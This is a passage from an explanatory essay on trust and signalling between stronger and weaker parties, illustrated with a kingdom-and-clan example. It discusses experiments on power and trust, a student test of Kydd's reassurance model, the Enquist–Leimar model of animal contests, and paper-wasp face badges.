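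A stronger agent might make the same choice. It can know that threats will make a friendly neighbour less cooperative and still threaten, because it can't stand letting a hostile one get away with something. If the neighbour then becomes less helpful, the stronger agent may take this as proof that its suspicion was right, as in the spiral model.

### Does power make people less trusting?

The kingdom's starting estimate of the clan's goodwill did not depend on the kingdom's own strength. In real people, the two may be connected. In *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange*, Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2015) gave participants more or less power by varying how much they depended on an exchange with someone else. Participants with more power trusted that person less.

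*How Power Affects Our Faith in Others* (Reimann and Schilke, 2015) describes the research for a general audience. The four experiments included a negotiation and a trust game, so the result doesn't depend on a single task.

A simple theory of self-interest predicts the opposite. A powerful person can easily do without a weaker partner and so has less reason to treat that partner well, like the kingdom that hardly needed the clan's trade. Weaker people should therefore be more suspicious than powerful people. Schilke and colleagues think that people who depend on a powerful partner hope that partner is kind, and so come to believe it. In Eller College's *More power means less trust* (2015), Reimann explains that the alternative, feeling vulnerable to someone powerful and predatory, is "just too uncomfortable".

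If this explanation is right, weak people may be too trusting, and powerful people may judge their partners more accurately because they have less need for comforting beliefs. So the experiments don't show that powerful people are too suspicious. To find out who is mistaken, researchers would have to compare how much people trust their partners with how those partners behave.

Even so, a modest difference in starting trust could change how a stronger agent responds to a quiet year. In an earlier example, a kingdom put the chance of goodwill at 0.7 and needed it to be above 0.75 to stay at home. Half of all hostile clans would have raided within a year, so a quiet year raised its estimate enough for it to stay. If power has made the kingdom more suspicious and it starts at 0.5, the same quiet year raises its estimate only to 0.67, and it attacks. A second quiet year would raise the estimate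 to 0.8, assuming that a hostile clan that stayed quiet in the first year still has a one-half chance of raiding in the second.

In *Power, whether situational or durable, decreases both relational and generalized trust*, Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2016) extend their claim that power reduces trust, applying it to lasting power and to trust in people generally. People whose power is insecure also tend to trust less, because they worry about losing that power. A stronger agent may therefore grow more suspicious as its neighbour catches up, even if the neighbour's behaviour hasn't changed.

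These experiments involved exchanges between individuals who had no reason to fear violence. They measured trust in general rather than how people interpret a partner's decision to hold back. They are better evidence about the stronger agent's starting attitude than about how the agent will update it.

### Reassurance among students

Kydd's model predicts exactly when a cooperative gesture should build trust between two players who meet twice and don't know each other's type. Yoder and Haynes tested its predictions on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates, in 18 sessions that produced 8,046 observations.

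A computer paired the players at random and made each one benign or hostile by changing what that player could earn. The second-round payments used the payoffs from the earlier example of Kydd's model, rescaled to range from $0 to $1. Neither player was stronger than the other.

Each player knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The payments in the first round ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those in the second. Between the rounds, the players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type, and said how sure they were. A correct guess earned 50 cents.

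There were 18 combinations of starting trust and first-round stakes. The table compares the model's predictions with what the students did.

| | Kydd's model | The students |
|---|---|---|
| Benign players in the first round | Cooperate in 17 of the 18 combinations | Defected 43% of the time when cooperating was the better choice |
| Two benign players in the second round | Always cooperate in 14 of the 18 combinations | Both cooperated at most 54% of the time in any combination |
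| Medium stakes in the first round | Help only when starting trust is low | Also helped when starting trust was high |
| Low starting trust | Two benign players can still reassure each other if the stakes are right | Two benign players failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at medium stakes |

Gestures did shift the students' trust in the right direction. Benign players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round when that round was least important, and nearly 85% when it was most important. Players seemed to understand this, because their trust rose more after a partner took a bigger risk.

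Yoder and Haynes looked at benign players in situations where cooperating in the first round made sense, given how other students were behaving. Some of these players, the pessimists, defected anyway. When they saw that their partner had cooperated, they raised their estimate of the partner's goodwill by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for players who had cooperated themselves. They also guessed their partner's type correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators.

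Dislike of risk might explain why a player defected, but not why the same player was worse at judging others. Pessimism also cost players money. When starting trust was high and the first round was worth 0.6 times the second, cooperating at first earned players an average total of 91 cents, and defecting earned them 65 cents. Players played the game 24 to 43 times in a session and showed no sign of learning.

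Yoder and Haynes cite experimental work by Kertzer and McGraw, which found that worst-case thinking is a trait only some people have. If leaders differ in the same way, a weaker agent's good behaviour could reassure one government but not its successor.

The pessimists also make the absence of a gesture harder to interpret. In Kydd's model, when a gesture perfectly separates the types, anyone who doesn't make it must be hostile. Suppose instead that 43% of benign players and 80% of hostile ones fail to make it, and that the two types are equally common. A player who makes no gesture then has a 35% chance of being benign. A kingdom that gives its neighbours a chance to prove their goodwill shouldn't treat everyone who declines as an enemy.

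Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers may reason better than students, in which case the model might predict policymakers' behaviour more accurately. Many of the students were economics majors, though, and probably understood the incentives better than most people would. The effect of making one player stronger is harder to predict. A player who loses little when a partner cheats can trust more safely, but the experiments on power suggest that such a player may feel less trust to begin with.

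### How animals find out who is stronger

Animals that fight over food or territory usually want the same thing, so their contests resemble coercive bargaining more than reassurance. Each rival mainly needs to know whether it would win. In 1983, the biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published a model in which rivals learn this by fighting in small steps.

At each step, each animal gets an impression of its strength relative to the other's. Any single impression may be wrong, so the animal averages all its impressions so far and gives up when the average falls below a limit. The limit starts low, because one bad clash may be bad luck, and rises as the animal gathers more evidence.

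Suppose a single clash shows the difference in strength with a typical error of 2 points, and the errors follow a bell curve. The table shows how often the weaker rival's average would still suggest that it is stronger.

| Number of clashes | Weaker by 1 point | Weaker by 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 45% |
| 4 | 16% | 40% |
| 16 | 2% | 31% |

A clearly weaker rival soon finds out and leaves, while two well-matched rivals may fight for a long time. After 16 clashes, an animal that is weaker by 0.25 points is as unsure as a clearly weaker animal is after one.

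In this model, an animal that withdraws has learned something about its chances, and the winner can conclude that it is probably stronger. A clan that has never fought the kingdom has no such experience for its quiet behaviour to reflect, and the kingdom has no impressions of its own to average. Small border clashes could give both sides this experience but would reveal little about goodwill, because a peaceful clan might defend its border as fiercely as a hostile one.

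### What happens to a wasp that looks too strong

Some animals can avoid most fighting by displaying their strength. Females of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* have black markings on their faces. Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* explains that females with more spots and wavier edges tend to be larger and to rank higher in the colony. Biologists call such a marking a badge of status.

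It isn't obvious why weak wasps don't have these markings too, if extra black pigment takes few resources to produce. Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, tested whether other wasps punish wasps with false markings. They used model-aeroplane paint to make some faces look more dominant and others less so, and painted a control group without changing the pattern. Painting the control wasps didn't make their fights worse, so the smell or feel of paint can't explain the results.

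When low-ranking wasps wore the spots of dominant ones, the wasps they met harassed them more often and for longer, according to Live Science's *Nature Hates a Fraud*. A false badge can therefore harm its wearer even if it is easy to make.

A made-up example shows how often rivals must test such a badge to deter weak wasps from faking it. Suppose looking dominant is worth 2 points to any wasp, and a fight with a suspicious rival takes 5 points from a weak wasp and 0.5 from a strong one. False spots then benefit a weak wasp only if the chance of such a fight is below 40%. At 40%, a strong wasp loses an average of 0.2 points to these fights, so it still benefits from its spots. The kingdom likewise has to challenge some shows of strength to discourage bluffs.

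Unlike the harassed wasps, which looked stronger than they were, the Chinese army in Korea looked weaker than it was. Rivals have good reason to test a show of strength, because exposing a false one lets them take the bluffer's food or rank. They may see no reason to test apparent weakness until they want something, and a side hiding its strength may hope they attack. The wasps' facial badge is also a limited guide, because populations of this species differ in how much their faces vary and how much rivals rely on them.
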